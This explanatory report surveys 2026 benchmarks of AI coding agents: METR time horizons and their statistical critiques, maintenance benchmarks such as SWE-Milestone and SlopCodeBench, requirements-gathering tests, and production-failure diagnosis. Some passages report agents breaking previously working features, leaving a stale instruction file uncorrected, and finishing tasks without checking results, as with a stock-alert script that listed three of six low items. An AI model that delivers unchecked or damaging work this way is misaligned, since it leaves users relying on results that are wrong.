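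Two tasks are too few to measure how far behind models are on judgment in general, or how fast they are catching up. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Real assignments at OpenAI

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents. According to Newsroom America, the paper reports that agents perform worse on tasks employees assign them than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set.

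EconoTimes gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished an assignment without a person stepping in:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we fit METR's kind of curve to the two October figures, using the middle of each band, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours, or about one-eighteenth of a 40-hour week. The March figures give about 50 minutes, so the horizon would have doubled roughly every five months. These estimates are rough because each curve has only two points, but they suggest that agents are improving quickly on real work too, from a much lower starting point.

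OpenAI and METR also define success differently. OpenAI would not count an agent as finishing alone if it needed one hint from a researcher, though it might have saved most of a day's work. METR's tasks have complete instructions, so its models should need fewer hints. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so its figures don't isolate improvements in the agents. Researchers may give an agent harder work as they come to trust it, which would hide some progress, or they may learn which jobs suit it, which would exaggerate progress.

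Success varied even more by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of assignments to watch training runs for problems, but on 25% of assignments to write the production code that runs finished models for users. The coding jobs may have been longer, which would explain part of the difference.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as that inside Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

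Naam is right that METR's hours shouldn't be read as hours of ordinary work. But his ratios use estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than horizons that METR measured. The 80% horizon also depends more on the choice of curve than the 50% horizon does, so an 18-fold gap at 50% and a 33-fold gap at 80% could both fairly describe the same agents.

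In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which publishes that index, gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on the index. Epoch does research, so this is less direct evidence about software than OpenAI's figures.

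### Contractors and maintainers

Part of the gap may come from the people METR times. For the 2025 paper, METR compared outside contractors with its own maintainers on issues from its internal code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, chrisg777's notes on the paper. They were skilled but had to learn how the code worked before they could change it.

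A time horizon measured in contractor hours can therefore be much longer than one measured in maintainer hours. If contractors also took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on week-long tasks, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours would take a maintainer about two to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers usually know the code they work on. If OpenAI's estimates of human effort assume someone with that knowledge, its two-hour horizon is easier to reconcile with METR's horizon of a work week.

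However, the ratio should shrink as tasks get longer. Suppose a newcomer needs nine hours to learn a codebase. A fix that takes the maintainer one hour would take the newcomer ten, but a project that takes the maintainer 40 hours would take the newcomer 49, about 20% more. Bigger projects usually require people to learn more of the code, so the ratio wouldn't fall that fast, but applying the full 5- to 18-fold ratio to a week of work would be a mistake. Many of METR's tasks are also self-contained, so no insider could do them much faster.

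The choice of human to compare the agent with matters most for claims about replacement. METR usually measures a task by how long it takes someone new to the codebase. That is about right for a company deciding whether to hire a contractor for a small job in an unfamiliar codebase, but it would be the wrong measure for a company deciding whether to keep an engineer who has worked on its booking system for six years, because she already knows the code.

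### How much error the estimates contain

Critics have found substantial problems with METR's horizons as numbers of hours, and much smaller problems with the trend.

Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found it close to METR's assumption except between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on tasks not used to fit it more accurately than their version of METR's method did.

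This correction mainly affects older models, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. It barely changes the estimates for recent models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. They also scored each model's general ability without converting the score into hours. After rescaling, those scores almost exactly matched METR's published trend. METR's chart may therefore show fairly well how ability has improved, even where the labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

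The human times are also uncertain. In its March analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual engineers' times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task that an expert estimates at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160. Better timings would be expensive, since timing four engineers on one week-long task means paying for about 160 hours of work, and some of them may fail the task.

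ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on LessWrong in late November, carried this uncertainty through to the final results. Depending on how the human times are wrong, the effects differ:

- Including random uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one engineer and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.
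- Counting the engineers who failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that defeats half the people who try it is harder than the successful times suggest.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. That would bias the results by making those tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower than it was.

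METR's own checks mostly lowered recent horizons. Random errors tend to make the tasks at the top of the range look longer than they are. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The curve is also sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved. The extra passes made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

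A handful of tasks can also greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of that drop came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems about optimisation. Opus 4.6 did far better on those few tasks than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate.

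These checks concern METR's older tasks, none of which took longer than 30 hours and which had become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. The November set has longer tasks, but difficulty may not keep rising with human time at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian point out that among tasks that take weeks, difficulty could level off again or rise steeply.

Even so, the errors found so far are too small to turn rapid growth into slow growth. An error of a factor of 2.3 would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. But at one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. Someone who distrusts METR's hours could reasonably conclude that AI reached a given level a few months earlier or later than the chart suggests.

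Neither METR's tests nor the contractor comparison shows how well agents handle larger systems. In the 2025 paper, models did worse on messier tasks, which more closely resemble everyday work, but they had improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. OpenAI's figures also suggest similar growth from a lower starting point.

### Large programs with an exact target

Two other benchmarks test agents on large or difficult programming problems. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, an agent rebuilds an existing program from its behaviour. On FrontierCS 2, the best agent passed 28 of 48 tasks, or 58%.

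Each of these benchmarks gives the agent an exact target. In MirrorCode, the original program defines what the new one should do. If an agent rebuilt the dental company's waiting list this way, it could learn from the existing software whether the first offer goes to the patient who has waited longest or to the one in pain. A perfect copy would also reproduce the software's mistakes, such as sending offers at five in the morning to the clinic in the other time zone, and would still get full marks.

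Some paid work has a target like this. A company moving old software to a new programming language usually wants it to behave just as before. MirrorCode is fairly direct evidence about that kind of work. It is weaker evidence about new features, where the engineer has no finished program to copy and the customer may change their mind after seeing the first version.

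## Can AI agents maintain a codebase through repeated changes?

AI agents working alone through a long series of changes do much worse than their scores on single tasks suggest. In early 2026, agents that scored above 80% on separate tasks scored 38% at best when each task started from their own earlier code. They kept adding features but also kept breaking old ones. Most of the evidence concerns models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. In the newest scores, from the SlopCodeBench benchmark, the best model of late 2026 does only slightly better than the best model of that spring.

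The question matters because maintenance accounts for most of what software costs. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic estimate of 60% to 80% of the lifetime total.

### Two patches that pass the same tests

Suppose the dental company wants to stop texting patients at night. Its software sends waiting-list offers and appointment reminders. One agent writes the rule "nothing before 8 a.m." into the code for offers, then copies it into the code for reminders. Another agent puts the rule in the one function that sends every text. The tests check both kinds of message to make sure neither is sent before 8 a.m., and both patches pass.

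Over the next year the company adds bills, surveys and check-up notices. The new messages follow the rule automatically with the second patch, but with the first, whoever adds them has to know about the rule and copy it again. Then the clinics ask for nine o'clock on Sundays, which takes one edit with the second patch and five with the first. If an agent finds only four of the five places, some patients will get a text too early, and the tests may not catch it.

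Engineers call this kind of extra work in later changes *technical debt*. Ward Cunningham coined the term in 1992, comparing the extra work to interest on a loan. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites an estimate that developers waste 23% of their working time on it. Some debt is worth taking on. For example, the quicker patch would be better if the company planned to stop sending texts next month.

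A benchmark can test for this debt by checking how the code is organised as well as what it does. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 21 small C++ projects, each with a change request, hidden tests and a hidden check of the code's structure. In one task, an agent extends an addition function to new kinds of number over three steps. In 17 of the 23 combinations of model and set-up tested, the agent wrote a separate copy of the function for each kind. Those copies work but fail the structural check, because a single general function would have handled every kind.

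On average, the 23 combinations passed both the tests and the structural check on 36.2% of the projects, and the best combination passed both on 57.1%. Another 13.3% of attempts passed the tests but not the structural check, so slightly more than a quarter of the attempts that passed the tests left code that Zhu and colleagues considered hard to maintain. Success fell from 53.5% on single changes to 20.6% on changes made in several steps.

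Maintainers might disagree with some of these verdicts. The addition task appears to account for 17 of the 64 attempts that worked but failed on structure, and a few one-line copies would do little harm in most projects. Some structural checks only search for telltale text, such as a particular command for reading numbers. These searches can show that an agent ignored the intended design, but not how much trouble that choice would cause later.

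### Building on earlier mistakes

To measure how much an agent's changes hinder later work, researchers have to make agents build on their own code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out that falling scores over a series of tasks aren't enough evidence, because the later tasks may be harder to begin with.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *SWE-Milestone* by running the same tasks in two ways. Their benchmark, released in March 2026 as EvoClaw, has 98 milestones from the histories of seven open-source projects. A milestone is a group of related changes that touches about 27 files on average. The agent starts each milestone from the project's real code in one condition, and from whatever it has built so far in the other.

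The best models scored over 80% when they started from the real code. When they built on their own code, the highest score was 38.0%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The drop was largest on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93.2% to 21.1%. No model building on its own code fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones, and most of the completed milestones came early in the series.

The score combines two measures. Recall is the share of the tests for new features that pass. Precision compares the tests an agent fixed with the ones it broke:

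```
precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)
```

Opus 4.6's average recall was 55% and its average precision was 37%. Precision this low can result from fairly limited damage. The average milestone has about 17 tests for new features and 6,218 for old ones. An agent that passes all 17 and breaks 30 of the others has a precision of 18/48, or 37.5%, although more than 99% of the old tests still pass. The 30 failures might also have a single cause.

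Still, the bugs that agents introduced spread into features built on top of them, even as the agents kept completing new features at a nearly steady rate. This problem is probably worse in the benchmark than it would be in a company, because the grader tests a separate copy of the code while the agent moves on to the next milestone. In a company, users or automated tests would expose some of the bugs, and an engineer could have them fixed before anyone built on them.

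### Twenty rounds of feedback

SWE-CI gives agents some of that feedback. It imitates continuous integration, in which developers merge small changes often and run automatic tests on each one. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python repositories. In each task, the agents start from an old version of the code and try to reach a later one. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of edits) apart.

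Two agents share the work. The "architect" looks at the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and the "programmer" changes the code to meet them. They then repeat the process for up to 20 rounds. After each round, Chen and colleagues count the passing tests, *n*, and compare them with the number that passed at the start, *n₀*, and the number that pass in the target version, *n\**:

```
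a = (n - n₀) / (n* - n₀)    if n ≥ n₀
a = (n - n₀) / n₀           if n < n₀

EvoScore = (γ·a₁ + γ²·a₂ + ... + γᴺ·aₙ) / (γ + γ² + ... + γᴺ)
```

In the second formula, *N* is the number of rounds, and the last *a* is the result of the final round. A value of 1 for *a* means the agents have reached the target, and −1 means they have broken everything that used to work. The weight γ is at least 1, and a higher value makes later rounds count more.

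Suppose 100 tests pass at the start and 150 pass in the target version. One pair of agents produces code that passes 140 tests, then 130, then 120, so its values of *a* are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Another pair gets the same results in the opposite order. With γ = 1, both have an EvoScore of 0.6. With γ = 2, the first pair scores 0.51 and the second scores 0.69, because the second pair's code was improving.

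Chen and colleagues tested 20 models, the newest from early 2026. Within each company, newer models always scored higher, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026. But most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked before. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so on more than half.

These rates are probably too pessimistic, because the programmer agent wasn't allowed to run tests. An agent in ordinary use can run the tests after each edit and repair what it broke. The finding about code structure depends less on this restriction. On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models beat the human developers on surface style, such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that penalises complicated logic.

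### A whole release at once

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests a single larger update rather than a long series of changes. An agent gets a project's code and the notes for its next release, and has to make all the changes the notes describe. The 48 tasks come from seven Python projects, and the reference solutions edit 21 files on average.

In results from early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 25% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 22.9%, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Le and colleagues call 25% the best result, but their table lists 39.6% for GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, when run with an agent program called SWE-agent. The same model completed only 4.2% with another program, OpenHands.

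With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 25% runs from about 15% to 39%, so the ranking means little. Larger releases were much harder. The tasks that every model failed combined about 15 pull requests on average, while the easiest combined fewer than two. Since each agent submits only one patch, SWE-EVO shows how well agents handle a large, coordinated change, but not whether they can keep building on the code they wrote.

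### How agents' own code decays

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to keep extending their own code as the specification changes. It has 36 problems with a total of 196 steps, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent sees the new specification and its existing code, but has no memory of writing that code. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python code, then later has to add other programming languages, a more advanced kind of search and automatic corrections. An agent that built Python into every part of the tool at the start now has a lot to rewrite.

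Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. *Erosion* is the extent to which a program's complexity has piled up in a few tangled functions. It uses a standard measure of complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function:

```
mass = complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
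```

For example, a function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200. Five simpler functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 4, have a combined mass of 100. If these six functions make up the whole program, its erosion is 200/300, or 0.67.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the 473 Python repositories that Orlanski and colleagues used for comparison. Verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the repositories. The verbosity rules came partly from complaints about AI-written code, which may have made the agents look worse. The agents also had no instructions about code quality in these runs.

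GPT-5.5 had the best result in the original study, passing every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no model solved a whole problem. Decay explains only part of these failures. The reported averages imply that agents passed all the new tests at about a quarter of the first checkpoints, when they had no old code to maintain, and at about 7% of the last ones. The hidden tests cover unusual cases that agents have to infer from the specification, and agents missed many of them from the beginning.

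Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes models from the second half of 2026. The table gives each model's result at the effort setting where it most often passed every test.

| Model | Period | All tests passed, old and new | All new tests passed | Core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | First half of 2026 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
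| Claude Fable 5.1 | Second half of 2026 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Second half of 2026 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Second half of 2026 | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

GPT-6 Astra passed every test at 32 checkpoints, only three more than GPT-5.5. The newer models improved more on the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification mentions or shows. Astra's verbosity was below the average for the human repositories, but the comparison may not be exact because Snorkel AI now lists more rules for wordy code than the original study did.

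At higher effort settings, both Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote cleaner code, but only Astra's became more correct. Astra's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.56, and the share of checkpoints where it passed every test rose from 14.8% to 16.3%. Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50, but it passed every test slightly less often, and its cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17.

### Can agents clean up after themselves?

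People who are optimistic about AI can reasonably reply that technical debt is a problem largely because engineers' time is expensive, and an agent can refactor code for a few dollars. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $3.87 per checkpoint. If a clean-up after each feature cost about the same, a company would spend less on it than on ten minutes of an engineer's time.

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describes three experienced developers who hand mechanical refactoring and clean-up to agents. One of them, Steinberger, has agents do all of it, including removing duplicated code and restructuring files. According to another account in the same study, the code ended up better organised than it would otherwise have been because refactoring took little effort. In the study of merged pull requests described earlier, the agent that wrote the code also made about 70%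 of the later bug fixes.

When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a simple instruction to avoid a list of bad habits, the average erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the average for the human repositories. But the share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Of the three models given this instruction, only GPT-5.4 ended with better code than it started with.

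Without such instructions, agents tend not to clean up a codebase. Orlanski's blog post *agent copy pasta*, about an earlier version of the benchmark, calls them "exceptionally lazy" about extending their own code. In 133 runs reported in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents followed an outdated note about where to find a file. They found the right place in 130 of those runs, but they hadn't been asked to correct the note and finished the job without doing so, leaving the next agent to waste the same effort. Earlier studies cited in *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) found that when agents do refactor, they mostly rename things and make the style consistent, and seldom change the underlying design.

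Most of this evidence is about what agents do by default, and a company can change that by scheduling clean-up as a separate job. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test a clean-up step between features. Such a step might well improve the results considerably, and testing it would be the fairest trial of the optimists' argument.

Even when refactoring is easy, an agent still has to know what the code is supposed to do. Suppose it is merging the dental software's five copies of the night-time rule and finds that one uses nine o'clock instead of eight. The difference could be a typo, or a clinic could have asked for it. If nobody wrote the reason down, the agent has to ask someone.

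### Maintenance in a bank

Business software often has rules that depend on one another, and coding benchmarks may contain too few of them. In *Beyond Surface Metrics* (November 2026), Eun, who works at KPMG Korea, compared 2,925 maintenance issues from Apache Fineract, an open-source banking system, with 944 tasks from the benchmarks SWE-bench Pro, SWE-EVO and SWE-PolyBench (Java tasks only). Eun recorded which of 12 kinds of condition each task had to meet, such as calculating accurately or preserving old data.

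The benchmark tasks had more conditions on average, 2.24 compared with 1.78 for the banking issues. But 49% of the banking issues with a condition about time also had one about calculation, compared with 6% of the benchmark tasks with a condition about time. In one Fineract issue, bank staff need to change a loan's interest rate from a date in the past, even if the customer has already paid some instalments due after that date. The software then has to recalculate the repayments from that date without changing the number of instalments.

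Banking involves a lot of dates and sums, so other kinds of business software may look more like the benchmarks. Eun also classified all the benchmark tasks alone. Eun didn't run any agents on those tasks, so the study doesn't show how much worse agents would do on the banking issues.

Eun also looked closely at four benchmark tasks, and one of them shows how tests can miss maintenance work. It comes from the forum software NodeBB, which was changing how users limit who can message them. The issue explicitly called for converting existing users' old settings to the new system. The tests that Eun inspected create new users and never run the conversion, so an agent could leave it out and still pass. Anyone who had blocked messages from strangers before the update might then start receiving them again.

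## How well can AI gather requirements, design systems and run them in production?

AI agents have become fairly good at the parts of this work that researchers know how to test. In one test of 100 tasks based on freelance jobs, agents questioned a simulated client and then built the software. The best agent as of October 2026 met every tested requirement 67% of the time. The best score for diagnosing staged production failures doubled during 2026, to about 64%. But these tests don't measure whether agents can cope with clients who change their minds, designs that have to last, or failures in systems that people are using.

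### What an engineer would ask first

Suppose the owner of a dental clinic writes to the software company: "Too many patients don't turn up. Can we take a deposit when they book?" Before writing any code, an engineer would want to know:

- How much is the deposit, and is it the same for a check-up as for a crown?
- Do children and emergency patients pay it?
- How late can a patient cancel and still get the money back?
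- What happens if the clinic cancels?
- If the card payment fails, does the patient keep the slot?
- Would a reminder the day before work just as well?

In a benchmark, the same job might look like this:

> Add `deposit_due(appointment)`. It returns $0 for appointments shorter than 30 minutes, patients under 18 and emergencies, and $20 otherwise. Add `refund_due(appointment, cancelled_at)`. It returns the whole deposit if the clinic cancels or the patient cancels at least 48 hours ahead, and $0 otherwise. If a payment fails, hold the slot for 15 minutes and then release it.

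Somebody has now answered all the engineer's questions, including the last one, because the description assumes that a deposit is the right idea. Grading depends on those answers. For example, a hidden test can't check the refund for a patient who cancels 40 hours ahead until somebody has chosen the refund deadline.

An agent can't work out the deadline, because no single value is correct. One clinic might choose 24 hours to avoid annoying its patients, and another might choose 72 because it needs time to fill the slot. An agent can infer FrontierCode's unstated constraints from the code, but it can't find a clinic's refund policy there.

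Design choices are hard to grade because their quality depends on later events. The engineer could store the deposit as a single number on each appointment, or she could build a general record of payments. The single number is quicker, and it's the better choice unless the clinics later want patients to pay in instalments, which nobody may know for two years. Other choices are trade-offs that good engineers could settle either way. When the card company's system goes down, for example, the software can refuse bookings and lose patients, or accept them without a deposit and lose money.

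In a 2025 survey led by MIT, Gu and colleagues listed evaluation, vague instructions and long-range planning among the obstacles to autonomous software engineering.

### Interviewing a simulated client

*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, a September 2026 review by Breaux and Singhal of Carnegie Mellon University, found no widely accepted benchmark in which agents gather real requirements, plan software around them and check that the result meets them. Breaux and Singhal don't claim to have searched the field systematically, and several narrower tests exist.

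The hardest requirements to gather depend on tacit knowledge, which clients don't realise they have or can't put into words. The receptionist with the paper waiting list may never think to mention that he skips patients who live an hour away when a slot opens at short notice. Breaux and Singhal expect models to be poor at guessing such things, because people seldom write them down and models learn mostly from what people have written.

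*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could gather requirements by interviewing a simulated customer about 101 websites. The customer, played by another model, opened with a short request and held back further requirements. The interviewer could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements. Claude Opus 4.5 uncovered 8% and usually stopped after about six questions, while GPT-5.2 used nearly all 20 and uncovered 13%. When the models reasoned step by step before each question, they asked useful questions earlier but didn't reliably uncover more requirements.

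The models found almost none of the requirements about visual style. The test format may partly explain this, because the models could only ask questions, while a human designer would probably show the customer two drafts and ask which one they liked. Jin and colleagues compared models only with one another, not with human interviewers, so 32% could be far below what a good engineer would manage or fairly close to it. Breaux and Singhal cite an earlier study in which AI interviewers made mistakes similar to those of human interviewers.

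### From the interview to working software

A newer test checks whether the answers lead to working software. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on freelance jobs from Upwork, where several of the researchers work. Each client had paid at least $4,000 in total. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. It can ask the client, again played by a model, any number of questions, and another model checks each reply for accuracy. The agent then builds the software without further contact and gets credit only if the result passes every test.

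GPT-6 Astra passed on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%. The margins of error are about nine points either way, so the order of these three could easily be different. Li and colleagues also ran two cheaper models under three conditions, which separates the effect of missing information from the difficulty of the programming:

| Model | No questions allowed | After questioning the client | Full requirements from the start |
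|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

When these models didn't ask the client questions, they almost never delivered what the client wanted. Asking questions gave Luna 62% of the improvement it got from having the full requirements, and gave GLM 52%. But Luna still failed a quarter of the tasks when it had the full requirements, and poor interviewing didn't cause those failures.

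The all-or-nothing grading understates how much of the work agents complete. Each task has about five tested requirements, and an agent that had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would pass only 59% of the tasks. But five requirements isn't many for a $4,000 job, so an agent that passes may not have delivered everything the client paid for.

The agents sometimes misunderstood what the client told them. In a separate run, they answered questions about what the client wanted and got between 3% and 6% of the initially hidden requirements wrong, even though the client had fully explained them. When an agent answered correctly about a requirement, its code passed the tests for that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when it answered incorrectly.

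The simulated client was easier to work with than most real ones because its requirements were exact and consistent and its replies were always patient. Where a real client had changed a requirement during the job, Li and colleagues kept only the final version. They also left out design-oriented jobs that they couldn't grade objectively. On average, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the original conversation. The rest came up later, when a freelancer might already have been writing code. GPT-6 Astra helped to write the tasks and tests, which may have favoured it.

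### Asking too little and asking too much

The instructions in SWE-Clar told the agents to clarify missing details, so the results don't show whether they would ask without being told to. Some benchmarks penalize asking. *NL2Repo-Bench*, a test of building whole programs, treats an agent that stops to wait for a reply as finished and grades whatever it has built. OpenAI's GPT-5 ended 84.5% of its attempts without declaring the work complete, typically after asking something like whether it should proceed. Such questions clarify little, but a company that trained its models to score well on this kind of test would be teaching them not to consult anyone.

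Asking about everything is no better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) had agents question a simulated user before coding. It warns that extra questions can take up the user's effort without improving the result, and that irrelevant answers can cancel out the benefit of useful ones. The dental clinic's owner might answer six questions about deposits but probably not 60, so a good engineer needs to know which details she can safely decide herself.

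Researchers often create vague requests by removing something from clear ones. In *ClarEval* (2026), for example, a model rewrites a coding problem to leave out the goal or a necessary condition, and the agent has to ask for the missing information. This makes grading easy because the missing information is known. It also means the user always has an answer, whereas a real clinic owner may not have thought about emergency patients until an engineer asks.

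AI can also help after an interview. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads transcripts and suggests needs that nobody stated, linking each suggestion to the passage behind it. The preliminary evaluation used 12 real interviews from cybersecurity operations. An engineer can check suggestions like these quickly, and a wrong one does little harm if she catches it before anyone builds it.

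### Tests that supply the design

Several benchmarks require a whole program but supply much of its design. An early one, DevEval, also known as DevBench, tested design separately. In *Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), models read a detailed description of each of 22 small programs, then drew diagrams of its parts and planned its files. GPT-4-Turbo compared each design with one by the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. It preferred its own designs in 98% of comparisons, which is less impressive because it was judging its own work. Its verdicts matched those of most human judges about 80% of the time when ties were excluded, but only 50% to 60% when they were included.

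GPT-4-Turbo passed fewer than 10% of the tests when it had to write the programs. Li, Wu and colleagues gave every model the reference design for that stage, so no model had to build what it had designed. A design could therefore look sensible to the judge and still be unworkable.

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) has agents write 104 Python libraries, each from a written specification and an empty folder. The paper presents this as a test of architecture as well as coding, but the specifications settle many of the architectural questions. They average about 18,800 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read), roughly the length of a small manual, and list the expected folders, the outside packages to use, and the names and inputs of the functions and classes. The agent needs these details because the grader runs the original library's tests, which call the functions by name.

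Even with this help, the best agent in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed only 40.2% of the tests on average. It passed 52% on libraries of up to 1,500 lines and 25% on those of 4,000 lines or more. No model got more than five of the 104 libraries completely right. Less than a year later, *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 75.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.8%. The set-ups may differ, and newer models may have seen more of these public libraries in training, but these factors are unlikely to account for all of the 35-point rise. The rise mostly shows that agents have become much better at carrying out a detailed plan.

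*RealBench* (2026) goes further and supplies the design as diagrams. *From What to How* (2026) includes a reference design for each of its 30 projects. A grader can compare an agent's design with the reference, but a different design might be just as good. The Pylint test that required the name `get_annotation` had the same problem, but here it affects the whole structure of a program.

In ProgramBench, an agent gets a finished program and its documentation and has to write a new program that behaves the same way, choosing the structure itself. The 100 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. According to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 20.0%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 11.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 8.0%. These are real failures, but not purely failures of design, because copying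 every behaviour of SQLite would be a huge job even with the best possible plan.

None of these five benchmarks tests whether a design was a wise choice. To do that, a researcher could have agents design the deposit system, then ask them to add instalments, and measure how much code they have to rewrite under each design. SlopCodeBench comes closest, since its agents have to build on their own earlier decisions, and its results suggest that those decisions are often poor. But it specifies each change in detail, so the agent never has to weigh the extra work of a flexible design against the chance that nobody will need the flexibility.

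### Finding a fault in the logs

Once software is running, engineers have to notice when it breaks, find out why and repair it without making things worse. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) tests the second step in half of its 200 tasks, which involve diagnosing a production failure. The paper comes from Cognition and from Mercor, which sells AI developers training data made by human experts.

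These tasks come from real bugs in open-source projects, limited to those whose fixes changed at least 100 lines in at least three files. For each task, engineers wrote an artificial version of the logs that software keeps of its activity, with 500 to 1,000 lines of normal activity and 10 to 20 lines that show symptoms of the bug. The agent gets these logs, a summary of the user's complaint, a description of the relevant functions, and developers' chat messages. It doesn't get a failing test, so it has to work out from these clues what went wrong. It has an hour to repair the program, and hidden tests check the result.

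In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, repaired 31.7% of the failures on a single attempt and 39.0% at least once in three attempts. Many failed repairs came from careless reading. On one task, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the logs and got almost 16,000 characters, then narrowed the results to 264 characters that included the relevant error. DeepSeek V3.2 ran one broad search on the same task, ignored a warning that the results were incomplete, and started editing files.

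The other 100 tasks involve connecting separate services, such as an online shop, a customer database and an email system. Opus 4.5 had the best score, 50.7%. More than half of the failures across all models came from insufficient checking. In one case, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote a script to warn a shop about products that were running low. The script sent its email but listed three products when six were running low, and the model never compared the list with the stock.

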